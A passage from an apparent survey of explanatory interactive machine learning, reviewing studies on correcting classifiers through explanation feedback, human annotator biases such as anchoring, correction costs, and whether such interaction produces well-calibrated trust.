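Five of Friedrich and colleagues' 54 scores rise, although they state that the scores fall for all methods on all datasets. Most of the increases are small, but HINT's score under Grad-CAM rises from 38.7% to 46.8%, even though HINT trains on Grad-CAM maps and its accuracy on the digits improved by almost 18 points. A user who judged that repair by the heat maps would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who judged it by accuracy.

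Each penalty also reduces the score most under the explanation method it trains on. RRR brings the input gradient score to zero, but LIME still highlights about a third of the square. The researchers call this overfitting to the explainer. A company that checked its repair with the same kind of heat map it had penalised would overestimate how well the repair had worked.

There are two replies. First, the scores usually fall under other explanation methods too, so the change isn't confined to the method used in the loss. Second, RRR's accuracy on the digits matched that of a network trained without squares. This is independent evidence that the repair is real, and it suggests that LIME overstates how much of the fault remains.

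On the skin photographs, however, RRR-G hardly reduced the advantage from the coloured patches, and accuracy without them stayed at 88.4%, even though the Grad-CAM score for the patches fell from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower score as proof that the method is useful, but it could equally mean that the penalty changed the heat maps much more than the decisions, as Dembinsky and colleagues found for losses that constrain gradients.

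The explanation methods sometimes contradict each other. On one of the digits shown, Grad-CAM didn't highlight the square for the uncorrected network, although the other two methods did. The drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the square, but a person who had only the Grad-CAM map would have seen nothing to correct. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that XIL assumes both faithful explanations and faithful feedback. Friedrich and colleagues suggest training on a mixture of explanation methods, which would at least make it harder for a network to satisfy the penalty by changing only one kind of map.

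### Photographs of men and women

Confounders in ordinary photographs are usually larger, less sharply bounded and less predictive than planted squares. Networks that classify people in photographs as male or female, for example, often rely on stereotypical objects or settings around the person. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested caipi, RRR and a combination of the two on 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female.

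A program again supplied the corrections, treating everything outside existing outlines of the people as irrelevant. The researchers tried 22 settings, varying the method, the number of counterexamples, the explanation method and the choice of examples. They chose either examples the network was uncertain about or ones it classified correctly with over 90% confidence. The table compares the uncorrected network with four of these settings.

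| Setting | Accuracy | Attribution on the background | Errors on men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.6% | 74% | 46% / 54% |
| Caipi, uncertain examples, 1 counterexample | 75.4% | 70% | 47% / 53% |
| Caipi, uncertain examples, 5 counterexamples | 71.2% | 82% | 51% / 49% |
| Caipi, confident examples, 5 counterexamples | 66.1% | 58% | 48% / 52% |
| Combination with Grad-CAM, confident examples, 1 counterexample | 73.3% | 51% | 47% / 53% |

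Most settings moved attribution from the background to the person, but 20 of the 22 lost accuracy. Satriani and colleagues discuss one exception, caipi with a single counterexample, which gained 0.8 points. Their table shows another, a version of the combination that scored 74.9%. The test set has only 257 photographs, so the larger gain is about two more correct answers.

Lower accuracy here may mean that the correction worked. If the test photographs contain the same stereotypes as the training photographs, a network that stops using them should score lower, as the sugar beet network did. But without test photographs that break the stereotypes, nobody can tell whether the correction worked or just made the network worse.

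The evidence on bias is also weaker than it first appears. Women accounted for 54% of the uncorrected network's errors, and errors became more evenly divided between women and men in 16 of the 22 settings. But the most even division came from caipi with uncertain examples and five counterexamples, which placed more attribution on the background than any other setting. Lower attribution on the background therefore can't explain the more balanced errors in that case.

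A more even split of errors between women and men can hide a worse result for both. Satriani and colleagues cite caipi with confident examples and five counterexamples as an improvement in fairness. But if half the test set is women, the network's error rate rose from about 27% to 35% for women and from about 23% to 33% for men, and the gap narrowed because men's results worsened more. The masks couldn't address stereotypes about clothing, because they marked everything inside the person's outline as relevant.

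Correcting explanations for examples the network was confident about generally gave better results than correcting them for uncertain ones. Active learning usually selects uncertain examples, but choosing confident ones makes sense here because a network can be confident for the wrong reasons.

Training time is a further obstacle for large models. In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on a small network, counterexamples roughly doubled the training time, RRR multiplied it by five and RBR by more than ten. They left large pretrained models to future work. The SHIFT experiment on a language model avoided this added training time by switching off features instead of penalising heat maps. Its gain in accuracy on balanced biographies is also better evidence that the correction worked than a changed heat map, although the researchers had chosen the confounder in advance.

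## Do explanations help people give good corrections?

The repairs on planted confounders worked partly because a program had the location of every confounder. A person has to notice the fault and mark it correctly. Active learning research has a similar gap. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* that researchers mostly tested active learning algorithms with simulated annotators that never make mistakes, although people mislabel examples even in simple perceptual tasks.

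Studies with real people can test whether explanations improve the feedback and whether the feedback is worth the time it takes. The two results may differ, because a doctor might correct every heat map perfectly but take so long that labelling more scans would have helped the model more.

### EluciDebug against plain labelling

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug, their email sorter, on 77 people, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Forty participants used the full version, where they could label messages by putting them in the right folder and also edit the classifier's list of words. The other 37 used a version with no explanations, where they could only label messages. The classifier started with five hockey messages and five baseball messages, and had 1,185 more to sort. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

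People with the full version spent much of their effort adjusting words. On average they added 34.5, removed 8.2 and reweighted 18.3. The table compares the two groups. The F1 score combines the share of items a classifier puts in a category that belong there with the share of the category's items that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | Full version | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
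| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| F1 with the words in use during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Which group did better depends on how many words the classifier could use. The labels-only version always kept the ten most informative words, while people using the full version ended up with about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the labels-only group did better. Text classifiers often use most or all of the words, so with an ordinary classifier, labelling would have been the better use of the half hour.

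Kulesza and colleagues emphasise efficiency instead. Each action in the full version raised F1 by 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for labels alone, and the labels-only group was never ahead after the same number of actions. But actions took longer in the full version. People using it made about 108 changes in 30 minutes, or one every 17 seconds, while the labels-only group labelled a message every ten seconds. Correcting words is therefore most useful when there are few messages to label, for example when someone has just created a folder.

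The understanding scores came from a test in which participants read 12 short messages and explained how the classifier would sort each one. People who had used the full version did much better when the deciding word had no obvious link to the topic (6.8 out of 8, against 2.8 for the others). However, only they had a chart of the important words in front of them during the test, so the score partly measures whether they could read the chart. Participants who understood the classifier better tended to build better ones, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

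This experiment can't show that the explanations improved the feedback, because the full version added both explanations and word editing. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied the two separately on a similar task and found that explanations made almost no difference to the accuracy people achieved. Much of EluciDebug's advantage may come from letting people edit words. The explanations do seem to have played some role, though it isn't known whether each removal they prompted helped. Participants removed an average of 7.4 of the classifier's ten original words, which they could hardly have done without seeing them.

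### Why sorting email is a favourable case

EluciDebug's users see the word probabilities that the classifier uses and change them directly. A heat map of a neural network is only an estimate of what the network uses, and a correction changes the network only through further training.

The type of data also affects how easily people can give corrections. Ghai and colleagues suspect that earlier systems that let people correct features all worked with text because keywords are easy to name, while ranking the attributes in a database of job applicants is much harder.

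Even so, people missed part of EluciDebug's explanation. The classifier also uses the number of messages already in each folder. A bar graph next to every prediction showed this number, but most participants in both groups failed every question about it. If people overlook one of the two components of such a simple classifier, they will probably overlook more in a large network.

### When the explanation persuades the annotator

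Ghai and colleagues used a harder task. They asked 36 people recruited online to judge from census records whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The participants practised on 20 records with the answers revealed, and could consult income statistics throughout. They then taught a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They judged the records for which the model's predictions were least certain, and the model was retrained after every answer.

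Twelve participants gave labels only. Another 12 saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The remaining 12 also saw a bar chart of the five features that had contributed most. Everyone gave 20 answers to an early model, which had learned from two records, and 20 to a late model, which had received 200 correct answers.

| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation shown |
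|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: correct labels | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early model: agreement with the model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: accuracy afterwards | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Late model: correct labels | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Late model: agreement with the model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Late model: accuracy afterwards | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

The models' gains in accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so explanations showed no overall benefit. But compared with seeing only the model's prediction, also seeing an explanation helped people who had done well in the practice round and hurt people who had done badly. The weaker participants became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, because people's judgement stays close to the answer the model gave them. They had expected explanations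 to help the least knowledgeable people most.

These results are tentative because each group had only 12 people. The effect on correct labels had a p-value of 0.03, and the effect on mistaken agreement was at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The results are plausible, though, because people need to know what determines income to spot what is wrong with a convincing-looking chart. If they hold up, explanation-based correction suits experts much better than the general public.

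The late model selected only records that were very hard for it to classify, and participants labelled just 54% to 59% of them correctly. Twenty more answers changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any group, with or without explanations.

Participants who knew something about AI reported a higher mental workload with explanations than with labels alone, possibly because they examined the charts more closely. Those who don't enjoy effortful thinking were less satisfied when given explanations. Kulesza and colleagues found no difference in workload between their groups, but their labels-only participants had to get through about twice as many messages.

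Ghai and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce anchoring, though their experiment tested neither. The system could ask for the person's own judgement before showing the explanation, or show only some of the features so that the explanation doesn't reveal the model's answer.

### What people object to

The explanations did change what people commented on. Participants who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the person's job, which wasn't necessarily what most affected the prediction. Participants who saw the chart commented on more features, and often picked out one that surprised them, such as the weight on being married.

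The 12 people with explanations wrote 258 comments over 480 trials. About 45% of the comments had no usable content and merely expressed agreement, for instance. Ghai and colleagues sorted the other 142 by what they asked for:

| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Give a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Remove a feature, add one or reverse its direction | 28 |
| Rank or compare features | 12 |
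| Consider features in combination | 10 |
| Other comments on the model's logic or on changes in its explanations | 11 |

Most of these comments don't fit existing methods. Caipi's experiments and the RRR loss allow only corrections that mark part of the input as irrelevant. A mask can't express one participant's request that marital status count "somewhat less", but EluciDebug's users could have made that change by dragging a bar down a little. The comments were also incomplete, with a median of one feature each. The model was retrained only on the labels, so the experiment can't show whether the comments would have improved it.

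Participants also rated each explanation, and their ratings were higher when the prediction was correct, so a single click can carry some information about the model's reasoning. But XIL depends most on people criticising the reasoning behind predictions they agree with. When participants agreed with a prediction, their ratings didn't distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. When they disagreed, they rated explanations somewhat higher if the prediction was correct, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.10). Ghai and colleagues infer that people may be less inclined to criticise the reasons for a prediction they accept than to credit the reasons for one they reject. If so, real users will give less of the feedback caipi depends on than simulated users do.

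### Whether early mistakes change later feedback

People can also anchor on their first impression of a model. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), students searched 30 cooking videos to check whether a kitchen's staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They used a search tool that recognised actions and objects. Some students began with rules the tool handled well, and others with rules it handled badly. About half of each group saw explanations of why the tool had matched a video to a search.

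Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the tool succeed early made significantly more mistakes about the rules. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Explanations neither reduced the errors nor removed the effect of order. They made students more confident when predicting what the tool would do, but about 60% of the predictions were correct with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

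If the same thing happened in XIL, a model that explained its first few decisions well could lead people to approve bad explanations later. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, doubt that it does, arguing that the task was unlike XIL because the students chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the tool. In their own two experiments, a total of 713 participants responded directly to the explanations. Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs of people, with a box that supposedly marked where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

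The researchers placed the boxes themselves instead of using a classifier, which let them control when the mistakes came. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs in one session, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed at 60% for the rest. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then told participants that the model was being updated with users' feedback, and gave everyone the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were correct.

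Pesenti and colleagues measured what share of the true face area the participant's box covered (accuracy) and what share of the model's box it covered (agreement).

| | Model improved | Model stayed the same | Model got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session: accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| One session: agreement with misplaced boxes, difficult photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Second of two sessions: accuracy | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
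| Second of two sessions: agreement | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Order had its clearest effect within a single session, on misplaced boxes in difficult photographs. People who had seen many mistakes early agreed less with the model's box. This effect is small, but it is in the same direction as the one Nourani and colleagues found. Perfect corrections would have scored about 0.125 for agreement, because half of the misplaced boxes overlapped the face by a quarter and the other half missed it. Between sessions, order had no significant effect on agreement and a tiny effect on accuracy for misplaced boxes, which was 0.68 after the model appeared to improve and 0.70 after it appeared to get worse.

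The difficulty of the photograph affected accuracy far more than the order did. In the single session, accuracy was 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on difficult ones. Missing over a third of a face could be a serious error for some methods, since counterexamples helped much less when simulated users marked only half of a confounder.

Accuracy was also lower when the model's box was wrong (0.69) than when it was right (0.80). Anchoring could explain this gap, but so could the scoring, because confirming a correct box earned a perfect score, while even a careful person is unlikely to place a box perfectly by hand. The experiments had no group that placed boxes without seeing the model's, so they can't show whether the explanation helped or hindered.

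The two studies are compatible. In the kitchen task, relying on the tool saved people from having to watch videos. In the face task, checking a box took only a glance, so people had less to gain from relying on the model. The face task also required no expertise, and in Ghai and colleagues' experiment the people misled by the model were those who knew little about the task. The larger study is good evidence that XIL can work despite order effects when mistakes are easy to see, but much weaker evidence for harder judgments, such as a radiologist deciding whether a faint shadow on a scan is relevant.

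### What a correction costs

The face experiments give a rough idea of how quickly people can correct simple explanations. At six seconds each, 40 boxes take four minutes. At that speed, the 1,000 or so masks that Ross and colleagues first needed for the colours problem would take 100 minutes, and masks for all 60,000 training digits would take 100 hours. Outlining a skin lesion pixel by pixel would take much longer than moving a ready-made box, and a specialist would have to do it.

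One-click judgements are faster but less specific. A low rating for an explanation doesn't show which feature is at fault. Users of ProtoPDebug give more information by rejecting a learned part, though the part itself can be ambiguous.

People draw less when they are asked to correct explanations only where the model errs, but they still have to check every explanation. In the single-session face experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were already correct, yet participants had to check all 40 to find the other 16. Making approval easy also makes the data ambiguous, because a careless click on "confirm" looks the same as a considered one.

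The training method determines how much harm incomplete feedback does. RRR doesn't penalise a confounder that a person fails to mark. If a person marks only the wolf's head, HINT's squared loss discourages the network from using the legs as well as the snow. Since people tended to comment on a single feature at a time, RRR seems safer with real users.

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things from the model, not only because some of them are wrong. Ghai and colleagues report large differences in which features people criticised and in whether they thought a demographic feature was fair to use. A participant who objects that being a woman lowers the predicted income may accept that the pattern exists in the census data and still want the model to ignore it. Another annotator who wants the model to follow the data would give the opposite correction. Adding more annotators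 can't settle this disagreement, because it is about policy.

For ordinary mistakes, Ghai and colleagues suggest cross-checking several people's feedback. Suppose each annotator misjudges 20% of explanations and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104,$$

so tripling the cost roughly halves the errors. But all three annotators see the same explanation. If it misleads them in the same way, their mistakes aren't independent and the majority may be no better than one person.

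Whether these corrections are worth the effort depends on how else the model could be fixed. EluciDebug's users were sorting hockey from baseball, where labels are easy to add and enough of them would eventually produce a good classifier without corrections. For the wolf classifier, the alternative is to collect photographs without the confounder, which can be expensive or impossible, so even slow corrections could be worthwhile. None of these experiments with people tested that case, because none used data with a known confounder.

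### Corrections from another model

One way to reduce the work people have to do is to have another model respond to the explanations. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes active learning with explanations, in which the teacher "can be a human or a large model". For example, a large model that can interpret images might be given the wolf classifier's heat map and mark the snow as irrelevant.

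The method can still belong to XIML, just as caipi does when a program simulates its user. But a system whose only teacher is a large model falls outside the definition, because no person gives it feedback. Explanations also have less purpose in such a system, since nobody uses them to understand the classifier or learn how far to trust it.

A model used as the teacher would be fast and wouldn't tire, but its mistakes could be systematic. If it was trained on photographs in which wolves usually stand in snow, it may also rely on the snow, and it would approve the same wrong reason thousands of times. Its training may also not cover the expertise that makes a correction valuable. In the sugar beet study, a plant biologist made the judgement about the gel.

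As a compromise, the large model could propose corrections, and a person could compare them with the explanations and decide which to apply. This meets the definition, because the person's response determines how the classifier changes. It would spare the person most of the drawing, but they would still have to examine the explanations. They might also anchor on the large model's proposals, especially if they don't know the subject well enough to disagree.

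## Does the interaction lead to well-placed trust?

XIML is also supposed to help people judge how far to rely on a model, which is a separate aim from repairing it. A user's corrections might fix a fault without the user noticing, or leave the fault in place while convincing the user that it is gone.

### The argument for trust

The table sets out Teso and Kersting's argument, which builds on Hoffman and colleagues' factors. It also lists what else must be true for the resulting trust to be deserved.

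| Trust depends on | XIL provides | Trust is deserved only if |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | Predictions to watch over many rounds | The examples are typical of the model's work |
| Understandability | Explanations | They are faithful and the user understands them |
| Directability | Corrections | They change the model as the user intended |

The argument makes it plausible that XIL affects trust. But a system can also gain trust by appearing competent, clear and responsive when it isn't, so calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the model's reliability, also needs the conditions on the right. Teso and Kersting clearly want calibrated trust, since in 2018 they wrote about justifiably establishing, maintaining and revoking trust.

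Suppose the wolf classifier is right on 95% of photographs with grass and 50% of those with snow, and 70% of the photographs show grass and the rest show snow. Its overall accuracy is 81.5%. A user who trusts every prediction to that degree has the right level of trust on average, but trusts the classifier too little on grass and far too much on snow. If the user tells the classifier to ignore the snow and its accuracy on snow rises to 90%, the user should trust it more on those photographs. If the correction has no effect, the user's trust should not change, even if the system acknowledges the feedback.

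Directability is the hardest of the three factors to connect with calibration. People have good reason to be more willing to use a system they can stop or correct, because its mistakes do less harm, but this control doesn't make the system's next prediction more likely to be right.

### Seventeen students and a rule about corners

Teso and Kersting tested part of the argument with a questionnaire for 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course. It described a machine that was learning to classify black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. The students knew the correct rule, which was that an image is positive if both top corners are white.

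They saw three learning sessions of five rounds each. In every round, the machine chose an image and predicted its category, and a knowledgeable annotator gave the correct label. The images, predictions and labels were identical in all three sessions, with three wrong predictions followed by two right ones. Only the explanations differed:

- The first session had none.
- In the second, the explanations highlighted the two most relevant pixels, and from the fourth round these were the top corners.
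- In the third, the explanations never settled on the top corners.

After each session, the students answered three yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many said yes.

| | No explanations | Explanations reached the rule | Explanations did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten random images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

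Explanations both raised and lowered trust, although the predictions never changed. In the third session, as with the wolf classifier, the predictions were correct but relied on the wrong pixels, and most students noticed. The students showed little interest in further checks after that session, which Teso and Kersting interpret as confidence that the model could not be trusted.

The 35%, 65% and 12% who thought the system had learned the rule were only six, eleven and two students. Every student also saw all three sessions, so they could compare the sessions and may have guessed what the researchers expected.

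A more important limit is that the students corrected nothing. They watched an annotator supply labels, and the annotator didn't correct any explanations either. The study therefore tests understandability but not directability. The evidence fits Teso and Kersting's 2018 conclusion that explanations can encourage or discourage trust. In 2019 they attributed the effect to cooperation between the user and the machine, which the study didn't include.

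The study also doesn't show that the students' trust was calibrated. They reasonably believed the explanations, but they would presumably also have trusted a faulty model if an unfaithful explanation had highlighted the top corners.

Teso and colleagues later summarized the wider evidence more cautiously. User studies support the claim that explanations help people reject a model that misbehaves, but there is less support for the claim that they help people trust a model that deserves it. Sometimes people lose trust in a model without good reason because they don't understand an explanation, or simply because they see the model's reasoning.

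One possible cause is that people trust models too much from the start, which leaves little room for explanations to increase trust. Teso and colleagues cite for this the work by Schramowski and colleagues that included the sugar beet experiment and a survey on trust. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) cites the same work more favourably, as showing that explanatory interaction helps people assign trust correctly. The two readings are compatible if people mostly corrected their trust by lowering it.

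### When correcting mistakes lowers trust

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who could correct a system trusted it less than people who could only watch. This is the opposite of what we would expect if directability builds trust.

The researchers recruited 153 people online and showed them 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The photographs had boxes around the human faces, which the researchers had made by hand but presented as the work of an AI system. One group said whether each result was correct. The other group also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so.

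Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total. Over the three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The corrections did not affect the system's accuracy.

People who repaired the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. Both effects were statistically significant but modest, and the difference in feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect didn't depend on whether the system improved, although the researchers had expected corrections to raise trust when it improved and lower trust otherwise.

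Both groups saw equally many errors, so the people making corrections had no additional evidence that the system was inaccurate. Honeycutt and colleagues describe these participants' estimates of its accuracy as too low. The researchers suspect that people remember a mistake better when they repair it, because that takes more time and effort than approving a correct result. Participants may also have resented the work.

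The lower trust ratings are less clearly a failure. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust by asking participants how much they agreed with three statements. One was that the system's outputs were as good as those of a highly competent person. Most people can find a face in an ordinary photograph, and this system got one photograph in five wrong, so it was reasonable for participants to disagree. The other two were that the system performs reliably and that it is easy to follow, and neither has an obviously correct rating for a system that is right 80% of the time.

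Too little trust can also be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who distrusted automated alarms and switched them off, after which accidents increased. But their own experiment measured opinions, not whether anyone would stop using the system.

The experiment also isn't a direct test of XIML. A box around a face is more the system's answer than a reason for it, so participants were mostly correcting predictions. And the two groups differed in two ways, since only one group made corrections and only its members believed that the system was learning from them.

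### Correcting the explanation instead

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) addressed both problems in three further experiments, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*.

The first used the face task again, with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. It tested the effect of repairing the boxes separately from the effect of believing that the system would learn. That belief had no significant effect on any measure. Compared with people who only judged the boxes, those who repaired them thought the system had changed for the worse. But the difference between the two groups' estimates of its accuracy fell just short of significance, and their trust did not differ significantly.

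This weakens the 2020 result, although Honeycutt and colleagues still state in their abstract that feedback lowered trust. The later experiment isn't an independent replication, since two of its four groups were made up of participants from the earlier one.

The other two experiments are closer to XIML. A naive Bayes classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks, and all participants saw the five words that had contributed most to each decision. The researchers had deliberately damaged the classifier so that it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history. One group gave no feedback for updating the classifier. A second group corrected the predictions and rated the words, and a third also changed the list of words to show which ones should matter. The researchers told the second and third groups that the classifier would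 update after each round of 15 passages, but again it never did.

Because all three groups saw the explanations, the comparison isolates the effect of correcting them. Trust, estimated accuracy and the perceived relevance of the words did not differ significantly between the groups, either among 144 online workers or among 94 computing students. The study therefore found no evidence that correcting explanations builds trust or causes the distrust that Honeycutt and colleagues saw in 2020.

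The experiments also cast doubt on how well people judge a model's competence by watching it. The text classifier was right on 80% of passages in every round, but participants' estimates of its accuracy rose over time, even in the group whose feedback would supposedly change nothing. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the passages in varied order, the estimates rose again, and participants also came to find the explanations more relevant. In the face task, estimates fell over time even though accuracy was constant.

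People can notice real changes in a system's performance. In a 2020 study, participants clearly distinguished a system that improved by 20 percentage points from one that got worse by the same amount. But when performance changes little or not at all over a few rounds, people's impressions seem to depend on the task.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the feedback is. A face is either in the box or not, so every correction reminds people that the system failed. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own view. They also suggest that participants gradually adjusted their ideas to fit the classifier's. If so, people could grow more comfortable with a bad explanation by seeing similar ones repeatedly. But the researchers didn't vary subjectivity within a single task,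 and the two tasks differed in other ways, including whether the system gave reasons.

### Feedback that the system accepts but ignores

Participants in these experiments were told that their feedback mattered when it didn't. A real product could do the same by accident, for example if a few counterexamples carry too little weight in retraining, or on purpose, to make users feel in control.

In psychological experiments cited by Honeycutt and colleagues, people trusted a team leader or a decision procedure more when it took their views into account, and less when it ignored them. An unresponsive system might therefore lose trust, as it should, but only if people notice that it is ignoring them. In the first 2026 experiment, participants who believed the system was learning gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that it used their feedback correctly, although it had used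 none of it. In 2020, people agreed more with a similar statement when accuracy rose than when it stayed the same, even though their feedback had not caused the rise.

Giving people control over a system can also raise their opinion of it even when the system gets no better. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study by Parra and Brusilovsky (2015) of a system that recommends papers to cite. Users who could adjust the system's weights found the same recommendations more relevant. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that people trusted a poor email classifier more when they could give it feedback, even before any of that feedback had taken effect.

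Guo and colleagues (2022) tested their noughts-and-crosses system in an online experiment where people could correct it visually or through rules. Being able to interact made participants more satisfied, while visual explanations mattered less. This supports the idea that directability is one reason people like a system. But satisfaction isn't the same as calibrated trust, because a user can be satisfied with a rule that the system stores but never applies.

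EluciDebug marks every prediction that a correction has changed, which would help here. For a large model, it might be better to run the same examples through the model before and after retraining, preferably including some that the user didn't correct. A general rise in accuracy isn't enough, because new labels could have caused it.

### A model that chooses its own examples

Even an honest and responsive system can give users a false impression if it selects which predictions they see. Teso and Kersting noted, for example, that users may see the model at its worst because active learning favours uncertain cases.

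Popordanoska and colleagues describe the opposite problem, which they call narrative bias. The predictions and explanations a user sees over time form a story about the model. If the model assigns high confidence to some of its wrong predictions, it won't query the user about them, and the story will be too favourable.

They illustrate this with points on a plane. The red points form 25 small clusters arranged in a grid, and blue points fill the space between them. A classifier trained on about ten examples has found only a few of the red clusters and labels everything else blue with high confidence. It therefore requests labels for points at the edges of the clusters it has already found. Once it has learned those edges, the user sees one correct prediction after another, each with a sensible explanation, and may conclude that the classifier works everywhere.

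The dataset has 941 blue points and 100 red ones. Suppose the classifier has found five of the 25 clusters and makes no mistakes around them. It then misses about 80 of the 100 red points, so its F1 score is only 0.33, but its overall accuracy is still 92%. A user who saw only its queries might think its accuracy is near 100%.

Every explanation in this story could be faithful. The bias comes from the choice of examples, so a better attribution method wouldn't remove it.

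### Letting the user choose from a global explanation

Popordanoska and colleagues' remedy is explanatory guided learning, in which the user chooses the examples. To help the user find informative ones, the system provides a global explanation $g$, a simple model that imitates the classifier $f$. The system finds it by sampling many inputs $x'_1, \ldots, x'_s$ and minimising the disagreement between the two models:

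$$\min_g \sum_{k=1}^{s} \ell\bigl(f(x'_k),\, g(x'_k)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that is larger when the two outputs differ. The explanation might be a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The user looks for a part of the explanation that is wrong, finds an example that contradicts that part, and gives the system the example with its correct label. The system then retrains the classifier and computes a new global explanation, and the cycle repeats.

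In the prototype, the global explanation divides the data into ten regions, each with a representative point and a predicted label. Popordanoska and colleagues tested it on the red and blue points with simulated users. The most capable user always chose the region with the most mistakes and labelled the misclassified point closest to its representative. Less capable users chose region $i$, which contains $m_i$ mistakes, with probability

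$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\theta m_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta m_j)}.$$

A larger $\theta$ represents a user who understands the explanation better. If one region contains 12 mistakes and another contains 2, a user with $\theta = 0$ is equally likely to pick either. At $\theta = 0.1$, the user picks the region with 12 mistakes 73% of the time, and at $\theta = 1$ almost always.

Guided learning with explanations produced much higher F1 scores than active learning, random selection, or a version in which users alternated between red and blue examples without seeing an explanation. Before the simulated user ran out of mistakes to correct, it matched a classifier trained on all the data. Active learning found only some of the red clusters within its budget. Users with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 1$ both did well, so the method still worked when users misunderstood some of the explanation.

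However, the simulation made the user's job too easy. Even a simulated user who chose a region at random then picked a misclassified point within it. A real user would see the regions and their predicted labels, but wouldn't be told which points were misclassified. The prototype also groups unlabelled points partly by the classifier's own predictions, so an undiscovered red cluster would appear as part of a blue region. To find it, the user would have to know or suspect that red points belong there. The test therefore shows that examples from the places where a model fails are valuable, but not that a global explanation would lead people to them.

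The experiment didn't measure trust either. Popordanoska and colleagues argue that their method is immune to narrative bias because the model no longer chooses the examples. That is true of the bias they describe, but they acknowledge that the global explanation may be too rough or that the user may misread it. A global explanation also takes more effort to understand than an explanation of one prediction. They suggest alternating between examples chosen by the model and by the user, and showing the global explanation when feedback stops having much effect. Their longer paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), reports advantages over other strategies but leaves reducing the user's effort to future work.

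A simpler safeguard is to include some examples chosen at random. In the case where the classifier had found five clusters, 50 random points would include about four of the red ones it missed. Popordanoska and colleagues point out that held-back test data don't convey the same information as a global explanation. Four mistakes wouldn't show where the other 76 are, but they would show the user that the classifier doesn't work everywhere.

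### Explanations made to win trust

The misleading impressions described so far were accidental, but Teso and colleagues warn that someone could also manipulate explanations deliberately to persuade people to trust a biased or faulty system. They call this a serious concern for explainable AI in general and consider existing defences insufficient.

Such a deception could exploit LIME, whose altered copies of an input often look unlike real data. A dishonest lender could build a system that recognises these copies and judges them by income alone, but rejects real applicants because of their age. LIME would then wrongly attribute the rejections to income.

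Letting users correct the explanation gives them little protection. If the lender's explanation never mentions age, nobody will ask the system to ignore age. If it does and a user objects, the lender can remove age from the explanation without changing its decisions. The user would then have seen a competent model, understood its explanation and apparently corrected a fault, so all three of Hoffman and colleagues' factors would favour trusting the model.

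An explanation penalty can have a similar effect without dishonesty, because training may change the heat map more than the decisions. A user who asked for the change is especially likely to take the new heat map as proof that the change worked. A safer test is to change only the applicant's age and see whether the decision changes. An outside auditor would need to run this test on the system that makes the real decisions, using applications the system can't distinguish from real ones.

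### What a better experiment would need

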